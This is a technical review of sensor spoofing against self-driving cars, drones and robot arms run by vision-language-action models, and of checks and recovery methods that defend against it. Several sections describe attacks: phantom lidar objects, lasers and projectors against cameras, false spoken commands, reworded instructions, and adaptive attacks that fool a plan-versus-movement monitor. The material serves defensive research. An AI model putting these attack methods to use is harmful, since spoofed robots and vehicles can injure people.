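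A defence called LIFE compares lidar with paired cameras in several ways. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it would miss the frustum attack, partly because it compares positions in the image and partly because it checks distance at only a few points. They quote LIFE's designers, who acknowledged trouble with false points behind or very near real objects. However, Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, and a check that compares distances across the whole object might still detect the attack.

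Real objects move smoothly. If a car accelerates or brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared, then over a fifth of a second its position can differ from a constant-speed prediction by at most 0.2 metres. A phantom that jumps 3 metres from its predicted position exceeds this limit. Tracking software applies a similar check, called gating, when it predicts each object's next position and rejects detections too far from it.

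A gradual attack can pass the gate, just as a slow drift in false satellite positions can. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated a phantom that seemed to accelerate towards a car waiting at a junction. The tracker used a Kalman filter with a gate set to accept 99% of genuine readings. It accepted eight of ten false detections in two seconds and predicted a collision about a second later. In a simulated motorway drive, one second of false detections made the car ahead seem to speed up and pull away, so cruise control would close the real gap.

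The tracker can require more detections before it confirms an object, but this delays its response to real ones. If a false object appears in 60% of frames, independently each time, it has a 68% chance of appearing in at least three of five frames and an 8% chance of appearing in all five. At ten frames a second, waiting for five frames takes half a second, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres.

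Radar measures distance directly, so it could help detect lidar points that place a car 10 metres too far away. It also measures an object's approach speed from the change in frequency of the reflected wave, which gives a separate check on a phantom that seems to accelerate. None of Hallyburton and colleagues' fusion tests included radar, so its value against the frustum attack remains a prediction.

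Radar measures direction less precisely. If it can separate objects only when they are at least 4 degrees apart, then at 50 metres it cannot distinguish objects side by side within about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. It may therefore detect a real car in the next lane and wrongly confirm a phantom. Radar can also be attacked directly. In their vehicle survey, Zhang and colleagues list attacks that create, hide or move objects in radar data, including some that use passive tags. Hiding an object usually takes a strong signal, which limits the attack's range.

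### Which errors survive tracking and planning

A detection error causes harm only if it changes how the vehicle moves. Tracking removes many brief errors because it can keep track of a known car when detection fails for a few frames, and can ignore an object that appears only once. An attack that hides an object must therefore keep working as the vehicle approaches. The altered cone in Cao and colleagues' simulation did this because its effect came from its shape and so lasted from frame to frame.

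An object has to seem close to the vehicle's path to cause hard braking, but close objects are harder to fake or hide because detectors receive the most detail about them. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that hid an object from a lidar as little as 5 metres away but became less effective as the object moved closer. Tracking and prediction can make up for this loss of effectiveness, as with the phantom vehicle described at the start.

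Hallyburton and colleagues used Apollo and a simulator to test whether a phantom object could make a vehicle brake. They recorded a drive behind another car, added a phantom in front of that car, ran Apollo on the altered recording and replayed its commands in the simulator. The vehicle made an unnecessary emergency stop in its lane. However, the tests of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher had used phantoms behind the real car, so the results do not show that an attack could both evade those defences and make Apollo brake.

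A wrong label can disrupt tracking even if the object's position is right. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data from nuScenes. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, discarded the car's history. The software then had too little data on the new object to predict its movement, although it had detected something there throughout. They tested only one tracker, and others may handle labels differently.

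A successful attack on satellite positioning can also make correctly detected traffic look dangerous, because errors in the vehicle's own position affect where it places other objects. Zhang and colleagues shifted a vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre, which made every tracked object seem displaced. In one example, the software then wrongly predicted that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle.

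Other errors often disappear before they affect the driving. Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects and may not predict the movement of one that is barely moving. One attack used small detection errors to make a parked car seem about to move, but Apollo would not have predicted that the car would move. Apollo also uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise bases its predictions mainly on the lanes. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, keeping a prediction wrong for six frames was much harder than making it wrong for one.

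Attacks deserve the most attention when they keep a real obstacle in the vehicle's path hidden, make a phantom obstacle persist there, or steadily change the apparent distance to the car ahead. The danger from misread signs and brief prediction errors depends more on the situation. For example, if the camera misses a stop sign, it matters less when the sign is also on the vehicle's map.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

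Tesla avoids disagreement between different types of sensor by driving with cameras alone. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree with the cameras. He wrote that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, says that cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is extracting it.

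Waymo's driverless taxis use all three kinds of sensor. When the company began driverless operation of its sixth-generation system in February 2026, it said that cameras, lidar and radar complement one another, each covering conditions in which another is weak. The carmaker Rivian similarly said in December 2025 that adding lidar to its future R2 models would provide three-dimensional data, redundant sensing and better detection in unusual situations.

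The worked example gives Musk's argument some support. Against an attacker who could reach every sensor, the camera alone did better than a two-of-three vote, because the additional sensors were easier to fool. Fusion can also fail under an attack that barely affects a camera-only detector. Cheng and colleagues' road patch more than halved the score of one version of BEVFusion but lowered the score of BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, by about 1%.

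In the same study, however, the camera-only detector BEVFormer scored 0.519 without an attack, while the six fusion detectors scored between 0.724 and 0.886. A patch on an object cut BEVFormer's confidence in it by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the fusion detectors. BEVFormer is a research model and may differ greatly from Tesla's software, so these figures are weak evidence of how a Tesla would perform.

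Removing a sensor eliminates its disagreements with the other sensor but doesn't show that the remaining one is right. Several cameras can check one another, but they all measure light, so darkness, glare or a printed patch can affect them together. If a lidar detects an obstacle where the cameras show an empty road, the vehicle can recognize that something is wrong and slow down before it knows which reading is false.

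Musk said sensor disagreement was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, which shows that a car with several kinds of sensor can operate there. It does not show how Waymo's or Tesla's cars would respond to a deliberate attack. The studies of Apollo, Autoware and research detectors cannot show this either, because the result depends heavily on how each company's software combines its sensors.

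## Robots controlled by a single learned model

In a self-driving car, a detector produces a list of objects and separate software decides how to drive around them. A vision-language-action model is instead a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", directly into movements of a robot arm. The sensor readings merge inside the network, so there is no obvious place to check them against each other.

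### How the model weighs its inputs

At each step the model receives one or more camera images, the instruction and, in some designs, the robot's proprioception, such as its joint angles. If the user speaks the instruction, a speech recogniser first turns it into text. Some models then output a single movement, and others output a series. The SmolVLA and π0.5 models that Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* predict 50 movements at once. If a robot carried out all 50 at a rate of 30 a second, one false image would control the arm for about 1.7 seconds. The arm's movement also changes what the cameras see next. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an error in one observation therefore leads to a wrong action and then to an error in the next observation.

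The network divides each image into small square cells and describes each cell by a list of numbers, its features. In many models, the part that produces the movement then takes a weighted average of these features, a step called attention. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, give the usual formula for the weights:

softmax(*Q K*ᵀ / √*d*)

Here *Q* represents the information the movement part needs, *K* represents what each cell contains, and *d* is the length of the lists being compared. Multiplying *Q* by *K* gives each cell a score. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights add up to 1.

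Suppose three cells show a cup, the gripper and an empty patch of table, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker covers the empty patch with a printed pattern that scores 4, the weights become 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, so the pattern counts for far more than the cup. In a learned model, a false reading influences its own weight, which normally does not happen in a Kalman filter.

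A designer cannot directly read off how much the model relies on each sensor, because the network combines the sensor inputs in many layers with different weights. The model also does not normally predict what each sensor should report, so there is no residual that a gate could use to reject a false reading. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that these models assume the analogue sensor signal is intact.

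### Attacks on cameras and microphones

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether physical attacks on sensors work against robots controlled by a single learned model. They simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, then repeated them on a real robot arm with one camera facing the table, another on the wrist, and a microphone.

In the camera attacks, a laser blinded the camera or added coloured stripes to its image, and a projector added a false picture. Radio interference on the image link changed colours or cut out part of the frame. Ultrasound disturbed the motion sensor in the camera's image stabiliser, blurring the picture. One microphone attack drowned out the instruction, and the other added a false command not to move. In this report, blinding the camera and drowning out the instruction count as jamming, while adding the false picture or the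 false command counts as spoofing.

The table gives the average success rate over four groups of simulated tasks, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting, and then the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm. OpenVLA is an open-source model, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that uses several cameras and joint readings. The other two models, π0 and π0-fast, also use several cameras.

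| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| Projected picture | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
| Radio: false colours | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Radio: missing part of image | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
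| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%, 0 | 62%, 7 | 18%, 0 | 38%, 3 |
| False command added | 47%, 3 | 2%, 0 | 78%, 9 | 86%, 9 |

In simulation, the three models with several cameras withstood the camera attacks much better than OpenVLA. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the extra cameras and, for OpenVLA-OFT, to the joint readings. But the models also differ in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an extra camera.

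Most of the advantage disappeared on the real arm. The three models completed 28 of 30 tasks without an attack but only 12 of 180 under the camera attacks. Lu and colleagues describe the real and simulated results as strongly aligned. The models were vulnerable in both settings, but these three coped far better with the attacks in simulation. Lu and colleagues do not state whether each attack affected one camera or both, so the results do not show how much an unaffected second camera helps.

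The microphone attacks did not affect the cameras, which makes these attacks a better test of whether one correct input can make up for a false one. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of the simulated tasks in a group where each scene had its own instruction, because the scene revealed what to do. In a group where the same scene could go with several instructions, it completed 10.2%. When the attacker added a false instruction instead, the model's success rate fell to 7% or less in every group. Correct camera images therefore sometimes made up for a missing instruction but not for a false one. Lu and colleagues link this weakness to the model's design, which makes it follow instructions more closely.

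Changing the text of an instruction has a similar effect. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used five automated methods to reword instructions for OpenVLA while leaving the images unchanged. The average failure rate ranged from 40% to 79%. This shows that correct images do not protect the robot from a false instruction, although rewording an instruction is tampering rather than sensor spoofing.

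### A coloured spotlight

In the spotlight tests by Watanabe and colleagues, the robot arm had a wrist camera and a fixed camera. The models also received the arm's own state, and the joint readings stayed correct under the spotlight. In 40 trials of picking up a ball and placing it in a bin, SmolVLA succeeded 67.5% of the time in normal light and never under the spotlight. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 77.5% to 25%.

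A second camera offered little protection because the lamp lit the workspace that both cameras viewed. The joint readings gave the position of the arm but not of the ball. The cameras recorded the coloured light accurately, so this attack is closer to an adversarial object than to a spoofed signal.

The attack did harm even without careful tuning. In one group of simulated tasks, random lamp settings cut SmolVLA's success rate from 81.2% to 15.4%, and optimised settings cut it to zero. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models perform poorly when their surroundings change slightly, even without a sophisticated attacker. Designers should therefore test the effect of ordinary lighting changes before drawing conclusions about security.

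### Comparing the arm in the image with its joint sensors

A designer can add the missing residual outside the model. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, compare where the model seems to see the robot's body with where the joint sensors place it. The check uses the model's own image features and needs no retraining:

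1. Use the joint angles and the known shape of the arm to calculate where the wrist, palm and gripper are in space.
2. Use the camera's measured position and angle to work out which cells of the image should show these parts.
3. Compare the features of every cell with typical features of the robot and of the background, collected earlier from normal images.
4. Give each cell a weight according to how much more it resembles the robot than the background. The weights add up to 1.
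5. Measure how far the robot-like cells lie from the expected region, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

The residual in the last step is

*D* = √(Σ *w*ₖ *d*ₖ²),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of cell *k* and *d*ₖ is its distance from the nearest cell in the expected region. If all the weight lies inside the region, *D* is zero. If a patch ten cells away attracts a tenth of the weight, *D* is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 cells.

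After an alarm, the software looks for the cells outside the expected region that contribute most to *D*. It hides them from the model one by one until *D* falls below the threshold or the number of hidden cells reaches a limit. The robot can then continue operating with the rest of the image.

Wang and colleagues tested the check on a real arm that OpenVLA controlled through one camera. The arm had to put a yellow toy duck into a blue bowl, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack. With an adversarial patch in view, it succeeded in 5 of 20. With the defence on, the check detected all 20 attacks and the arm completed the task 16 times. The patch was a printed pattern, not a spoofed signal, so the result is good evidence that the method works against this patch but only indirect evidence that it would work against lasers or radio interference.

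The simulated tests covered more attacks. The check flagged 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of normal images. For OpenVLA, that is about three false alarms in a task with 200 images. These did little harm because the software hid only part of the image. OpenVLA's average success rate when not under attack was 68%, whether or not the defence was used.

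One simulated attack added a picture of a second robot arm to the scene. For OpenVLA, the best of five image-only defences scored 0.78 and the joint check scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. A natural-looking arm has no strange texture for an image check to find, but it is still in the wrong place. This matters for spoofing because a projected picture can also look natural.

### What joint sensors can and cannot confirm

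The check should detect some sensor attacks, although Wang and colleagues tested only patches and the added arm. If radio interference cuts out part of the frame and shifts the rest, the arm appears away from its expected position. A delayed image has the same effect, but only while the arm is moving. At half a metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second makes the gripper appear 5 centimetres from its actual position. If a laser blinds the camera completely, hiding the affected cells cannot restore the picture.

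Small displacements are harder to detect. If 16 cells span a workspace 80 centimetres wide, each cell covers 5 centimetres, and a shift smaller than that can make a gripper miss a cup. A single camera is also poor at measuring movement towards or away from it. The comparison depends on the camera's calibration too. When Wang and colleagues turned the simulated viewpoint by 5 degrees, the check separated the shifted images from normal ones with a score of 0.95. The check can therefore detect that someone has knocked the camera, but the alarm alone does not distinguish a knock from an attack.

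The method also assumes that the joint sensors are correct. Suppose a magnetic field makes one joint sensor read 10 degrees too high, and the arm extends 50 centimetres beyond that joint. The calculated gripper position is then off by almost 9 centimetres. The check may raise an alarm, but the software will search the image for the fault. It protects the region where the false reading places the arm and could hide the cells that show the real arm. The robot needs a third source, such as a second angle sensor on the joint, to tell whether the image or the joint reading is false.

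Joint sensors don't measure where the cup is. If a false cup appears at the far end of the table and the image of the arm stays intact, *D* barely changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the perception of objects can escape their check. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that may be of this kind. The patch shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and OpenVLA failed in 72% to 90% of simulated attempts when the attacker had seen the first 40 images of the task. The researchers treat attention as a stand-in for the model's understanding of the scene, not as proof of why it chose a movement. The patch might also disturb the features of the arm, so only a test would show whether the joint check misses it.

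A false cup needs a different witness:

- **Depth.** A picture of a cup projected onto a table has no height. From above, the top of a real cup 10 centimetres tall should be 10 centimetres closer to the depth sensor than the table is.
- **A second view.** If an attack reaches only one camera, another can show that the cup is elsewhere. Both cameras will see a picture projected onto the table in the same place, so the software has to compare the object's height as well as its position.
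- **Touch.** Fingers that close on a cup 7 centimetres wide should stop 7 centimetres apart, and the motor current should rise. If they close completely, they have not gripped the cup.

Depth and touch sensors help only if separate software compares their readings with the camera's. Feeding the readings into the same model would give it another input to weigh, but would not raise an alarm when the sensors disagree. The sensors also need to be independent of the camera. Colour and depth sensors often share a housing and a cable, so interference could reach both. Touch can only confirm the supposed cup once the arm reaches it, and cannot reveal a real obstacle before the arm hits it. None of the attack studies in this section tested these comparisons, so the case for them rests on what each sensor measures.

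### Training on corrupted inputs

Training can make the model itself less sensitive to false inputs. Lu and colleagues retrained their models with simulated camera attacks in 30% of the data. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate under medium ultrasound blur rose from 0% to 66.6%, but it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4% when part of the image was missing. Success rates without an attack fell by about 3% on average. The test used the same six kinds of attack as the training, so it does not show how the models would handle a new kind.

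A model can also become robust by ignoring the information under attack. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with random changes of hue, brightness and other properties. The spotlight then did little harm in simulation, but the model did about as well on grey images as on coloured ones, which showed that it had stopped using colour. On a real arm in normal light, the training reduced success in a task that required distinguishing a red ball from a blue one from 78.8% to 48.8%, and 90% of the failures came from picking up the wrong colour.

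Keeping the hue unchanged during training avoided this. SmolVLA then chose and moved the right ball in 95% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. π0.5 reached only 51.3% and 55% with the same training, and it often confused the colours even without special training. Designers should therefore test a retrained model on tasks that require the information the training altered.

Yin and Zhang trained the model's image-processing component to keep its attention on the objects that matter for the task. Over 2,000 real trials, this raised average success under patch attacks from 23% to 67.4% without slowing the model down. About a third of the attacked trials still failed, and this kind of training provides no warning of failure. An external check provides one but depends on a trustworthy second source. The two methods can be combined, but retraining changes the image features.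 The designer would therefore have to collect new examples of the robot and the background for the joint check.

### Attackers who know the check

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested a different check on a model that writes a short plan before it acts. The check compared the plan with the robot's movement and separated normal from corrupted runs almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996. When the attacker took the check into account, the score fell to 0.493, no better than guessing. Under the strongest image attack, no combination of this check and a monitor for unusual movements raised task success above that of the undefended robot.

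The plan and the movement both came from the same attacked image, so an attacker could change them together. Joint readings do not come from the image, which makes them a better basis for the body check.

Wang and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks against their check in simulation. One patch had to preserve the features of the arm, and the other had to keep *D* low. The more closely each patch met its condition, the less it disrupted the task, until it did little more than a patch of random noise. But both attacks were variants of one method, tested on OpenVLA in a single group of tasks. Neither was designed to move the apparent position of the cup while leaving the arm intact, which is the kind of attack the check is weakest against.

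## What the robot does when a check fails

When a check fails, the robot has to decide whether the disagreement is real, which sensor is giving false readings, what to use instead, how long it can continue that way, and when to trust the sensor again.

### Whether the disagreement is real

The chi-squared gate described earlier rejects 5% of genuine readings, so a robot that tests a sensor ten times a second gets about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Ignoring a single reading does little harm because the next one arrives a tenth of a second later. But a robot that stopped or switched off the sensor at every alarm would be useless.

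The usual remedy is to wait for several failures in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that five tests in a row all fail is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. That gives one false alarm in about 90 hours, but it delays the response to a real attack by half a second.

Real errors are rarely independent. A gust of wind or a reflected satellite signal can last for seconds and make several tests in a row fail. Suppose 5% of tests still fail, but each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 1,800 failures an hour then form about 900 runs, and one run in 16 reaches five failures. The robot would get about 56 false alarms an hour instead of one every 90 hours. Designers should therefore count runs of failures in recordings of normal operation rather than assume that failures are independent.

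*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) accounts for this correlation by using one false-alarm probability when the previous test passed and another when it failed. A designer can measure both without an attack. The probability of missing an attack is harder to measure because realistic attack data is scarce, so the method treats it as unknown and works with a range of plausible values.

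A second, separate check can also filter out false alarms. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) tested this with DeLorean, a program that looks for the false sensor before it starts any recovery. In a small test on simulated drones, with no attack and a wind of 15 kilometres an hour, three existing detectors each raised false alarms in three or four of 20 flights, while DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in one of 20.

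### Which sensor is false

A robot with enough sensors to correct an error can recover the true state without knowing in advance which sensors are giving false readings. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) presents two methods for this, one of which searches a set for matching values. Many robots have too few sensors for this and need other evidence.

Sensor fusion makes it harder to find the false sensor, because a false reading shifts the fused estimate and correct sensors may then disagree with it too. DeLorean therefore checks each quantity that a sensor supplies separately, such as altitude for the barometer or tilt for the gyroscope. It measures how much the quantity changed between the latest two time steps and between the two before those. If both changes exceed a threshold, it marks the sensor as false. The threshold is the median change in normal operation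 plus three standard deviations, so a median of 5 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres give a threshold of 20 centimetres. A single jolt affects only one of the two changes, so it does not trigger the rule.

In simulations with one to four of the five sensor types under attack, DeLorean correctly identified the false sensors in 95% of cases. Three methods that only compared residuals with a threshold did so in 56% to 62.5%, but Dash and colleagues had adapted them from methods designed to detect attacks. DeLorean's rule responds to large changes, so a false position that drifts by a few centimetres per step should not trigger it. The paper reports recovery from some slow attacks but gives no identification rate for them.

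Andersson and Dán instead use the pattern of alarms to infer which sensor is under attack. Suppose a balancing robot has a camera that measures position and tilt, a wheel encoder that measures only position, and an IMU that measures only tilt. If the position and tilt checks both fail, either the camera's readings are false or those of both the encoder and the IMU are. If each sensor has an independent 1% chance of being under attack, the first explanation has a probability of about 0.01 and the second about 0.0001, so the camera is about a hundred times more likely to be the cause.

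This conclusion assumes that the sensors are independent, which Andersson and Dán consider reasonable because a powerful attacker could target any sensor. But if the encoder and the IMU share a power cable, one signal could make both readings false, and the second explanation might be as likely as the first. The designer should therefore include the shared entries from the dependency list in the calculation.

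When the alarms leave it unclear which sensor is wrong, the robot can make a test movement. Suppose a rover's compass and gyroscope give headings 10 degrees apart. If the rover drives 5 metres forward, the positions predicted from the two headings will be 87 centimetres apart, and an accurate enough position sensor can show which is right. Andersson and Dán's method considers only commands that are safe whichever prediction is right, and chooses the one that separates the predictions most. In tests on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart keeps upright, the method did better than methods that give outliers less weight or replace readings with predictions, especially in long attacks.

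A test movement helps only if the two explanations predict different results. It cannot identify the cause of the constant 30-metre gap between GNSS and map-matching described earlier, because driving along a straight road moves both predicted positions by the same distance.

When two sources disagree and the robot has no other evidence, it cannot tell which is false, but it can often choose an action that is safe in either case. If a car's lidar places an obstacle 20 metres ahead and its radar places it 35 metres ahead, the car can brake for the shorter distance. If two position sources place the car on opposite sides of a junction, turning would be right for only one of those positions, so the car should slow down and follow its lane by camera. Software called a safety filter can enforce such choices by changing any command that would lead to danger. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) proposes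 one that is meant to guarantee a robot's safety under severe sensor spoofing.

### What replaces the false sensor

The simplest replacement is another real sensor. Without one, the robot has to use a prediction. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, give each physical sensor a software sensor that predicts its readings:

1. Fit a model of the robot to recordings of normal operation, much as for the control invariants described earlier.
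2. Use the model to predict the robot's next state from its current state and the motion it is trying to make.
3. Convert the predicted state into sensor readings, such as altitude into air pressure.
4. If the real readings differ too much from the predicted ones over a short period, use the predicted ones.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on a drone with three gyroscopes, using software to insert false readings. A false roll rate of about 46 degrees per second made the unprotected drone flip over and crash. With the software sensors, the drone kept a stable attitude. A majority vote would not help if all three gyroscopes gave false readings, but each software sensor can work for a time without a correct gyroscope.

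The prediction drifts, so the software regularly resets it to the sensor readings while no alarm is active. A false reading can enter the prediction this way if its error is below the threshold. Choi and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot keep the error that small, because an outsider cannot follow readings that change 400 times a second. The gyroscope attack by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, makes that assumption look weaker, although the attack needed a device attached to the drone.

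*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the controller's commands instead of the sensor's readings. An ordinary controller corrects the difference between the measured and the planned motion, so it overreacts when the measurement is false. PID-Piper uses a machine-learned feed-forward controller, which computes commands from the planned motion and depends less on that difference.

DeLorean records the robot's state in periods of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the robot. When an alarm occurs, it discards the current period's records, takes the last state from the previous period, and uses a model to calculate the robot's present state from it. It replaces only the spoofed sensors' readings with the calculated values and continues to use the other sensors.

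Dash and colleagues compared these methods in simulation, along with an earlier method that disconnects every sensor after an alarm, even if only one sensor gives false readings. Each cell gives the share of missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination, then the share that ended in a crash.

| Sensor types attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Every sensor disconnected | DeLorean |
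|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64%, 20% | 100%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 2 | 20%, 56% | 20%, 64% | 84%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 84%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 4 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 82%, 4% | 88%, 4% |
| 5 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 82%, 4% | 82%, 4% |

DeLorean's advantage over disconnecting every sensor comes from the correct sensors it keeps, so it has no advantage when all five sensor types give false readings. On a flight with false GPS and accelerometer readings, a drone with every sensor disconnected climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its target. With DeLorean, a drone on a similar flight stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during the first attack and landed at the target.

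These results depend heavily on the test conditions. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) retested DeLorean with one sensor type under attack and reported a success rate of about 46% instead of 100%. The new tests added obstacles and required a mission to end within 5 metres of its destination instead of 10. Of DeLorean's failed recoveries, 81% ended in a collision, so a method can keep a drone flying and still steer it into a building.

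SpecGuard addresses this by training a recovery controller to respect the mission's rules, such as a minimum altitude or a geofence (a virtual boundary). The designer writes each rule as a condition that must always hold, such as "altitude above 10 metres", or that must become true within a set time, such as reaching a waypoint. The controller learns by trial and error in a simulator and receives a score for each rule. For an obstacle at distance *d* and a required distance *τ*, the score is 1 when *d* is greater than *τ*. When *d* is smaller, the score is

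2 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − *τ*))) − 1,

where *k* sets how sharply the score falls. With *k* = 1 and a required distance of 5 metres, the score is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres. The controller can therefore learn that 2 metres is worse than 4, which a simple pass or fail would not show. When the researchers trained it with pass or fail scores, it broke about 25% of the rules even without an attack. With graded scores, it broke none in the same test.

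SpecGuard completed 92.1% of simulated missions under sudden attacks on one sensor type and 90.4% under slow ones. It had no collisions, even in the missions it failed. Attacking GPS and the gyroscope together raised the rate of broken rules from 13.5% to 24%. A real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 missions, and a real rover succeeded in all 20.

Later work also uses reinforcement learning. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that a learned drone controller had an average success rate of 88% and no crashes under five types of attack.

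The DeLorean and SpecGuard studies both inserted the false readings in software, even on real vehicles. The results are good evidence of how the vehicles respond to false data, but a real spoofing signal might also disturb sensors that the software did not alter. SpecGuard also relies on a separate program to detect the attack and identify the spoofed sensor, and the study did not measure that program's errors.

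### How long the robot can continue

A prediction is useful only until its error reaches the limit the task allows. If dead reckoning drifts by 1% of the distance travelled and the robot can tolerate an error of 1.5 metres, it can travel 150 metres before reaching that limit, which takes 30 seconds at 5 metres per second.

An error at the start uses up part of this budget. If false sensor readings shifted the position estimate by 0.5 metres before the alarm, only 1 metre remains, which is enough for 100 metres or 20 seconds.

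The robot also has to keep enough of the budget to stop. A car at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 37.5 metres, so to stop within the 150 metres, the car has to start braking within 7.5 seconds.

A wheeled robot's position error grows with distance, so slowing down gives it more time before it reaches the error limit but doesn't let it travel farther. The error in an inertial prediction grows with time instead. With the accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared used earlier, a drone's predicted position is 1.5 metres off after about 17 seconds at any speed, so a slower drone covers less ground before it reaches the limit.

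A drone has much less time when it loses the correct tilt. A constant tilt error of 2 degrees makes it slide 1.5 metres in about three seconds. The attacks in DeLorean's real drone flight lasted 25 and 20 seconds, so they do not show how well the method would work during an attack of several minutes.

### Stopping, landing, slowing or continuing

The safe response when the budget runs out depends on the robot and on which sensor it has lost. Research on recovery has focused on drones and small rovers, so the comparison for cars and robot arms is based mainly on how they move.

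| Response | Car in traffic | Drone | Arm near people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Traffic behind may hit it | Hovering still needs correct tilt and position | Usually safest if the brakes can hold the load |
| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance | Leaves more time to avoid obstacles but uses up the inertial budget | Reduces movement before a stop |
| Land | Does not apply | Possible without GNSS, but the ground below may be unsafe | Does not apply |
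| Continue | Useful for reaching the roadside | Useful for leaving a crowd or open water | Useful mainly for releasing a trapped person |

A car has to stop using the spoofed sensor before it brakes, or it may still leave its lane, as in the LD³ tests described earlier. If the camera detects the lane markings, the car can follow them to the roadside. Otherwise, it may have to stop in its lane.

A drone that has lost only GNSS can still hold its tilt and height, so it can land, although wind will push it sideways. It should not return automatically to its starting point, because that requires knowing its position. If the gyroscope's readings are false, the drone needs a substitute for them before it can land safely. The SpecGuard and DeLorean papers both warn against landing automatically after every alarm, since the drone may come down in a dangerous place or the attacker may capture it.

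A robot arm can travel farther during the delay before the alarm than while it brakes. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second travels 50 centimetres during a half-second delay, then another 10 centimetres while it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At a quarter of that speed, it travels 13 centimetres in total. The arm could slow down after three failures in a row and stop after five. If the errors are independent, chance failures would trigger the slowdown only about four times an hour.

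A robot arm can usually use its joint sensors to stop even when its camera data is false. But cutting the power could make the arm drop a load, and locking the joints could keep a person's hand trapped, so the designer has to decide in advance which joints should lock and whether the gripper should open.

### When the robot can trust the sensor again

Choi and colleagues' software switches back to the real sensor once its readings match the predicted ones again. DeLorean and SpecGuard end their recovery when the detector signals that the attack is over.

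After a long attack, the prediction is a poor test of whether a sensor is correct. If dead reckoning may be 1 metre wrong after 100 metres, the gate has to accept a difference of at least 1 metre, or it may reject the correct sensor. An attacker can exploit this wider gate by moving the false position close to the prediction. It is safer to require agreement with another real source, such as a surveyed landmark, and to keep checking while the robot turns and changes speed. The robot can then give the sensor a low weight and raise it gradually.

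The robot should also discard anything the fusion software learned from the sensor during the attack, such as corrections to the accelerometer. Stored states may also contain errors from the attack. In one test, a gradually growing error went undetected through DeLorean's first recording period and shifted the drone by 3.28 metres. The drone still recovered because the error in the stored states was small. A slower attack lasting several minutes could leave a larger error in every stored state.

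An attacker can also exploit a fixed waiting time. If three seconds of interference make the robot ignore a sensor for 30 seconds after the interference stops, an attacker can keep the sensor out of use by transmitting only 9% of the time. A shorter wait reduces this effect but makes the robot more likely to start using a spoofed sensor again between attacks.

### Attacks that use the response

An attacker may want the robot to detect the attack. If half a second of interference makes a delivery robot stop for a minute, an attacker who repeats it every minute can keep the robot from moving. A spoofed position inside a no-fly zone can make a drone land where the attacker is waiting. A low false-alarm rate doesn't prevent this, because the attacker triggers the alarm on purpose.

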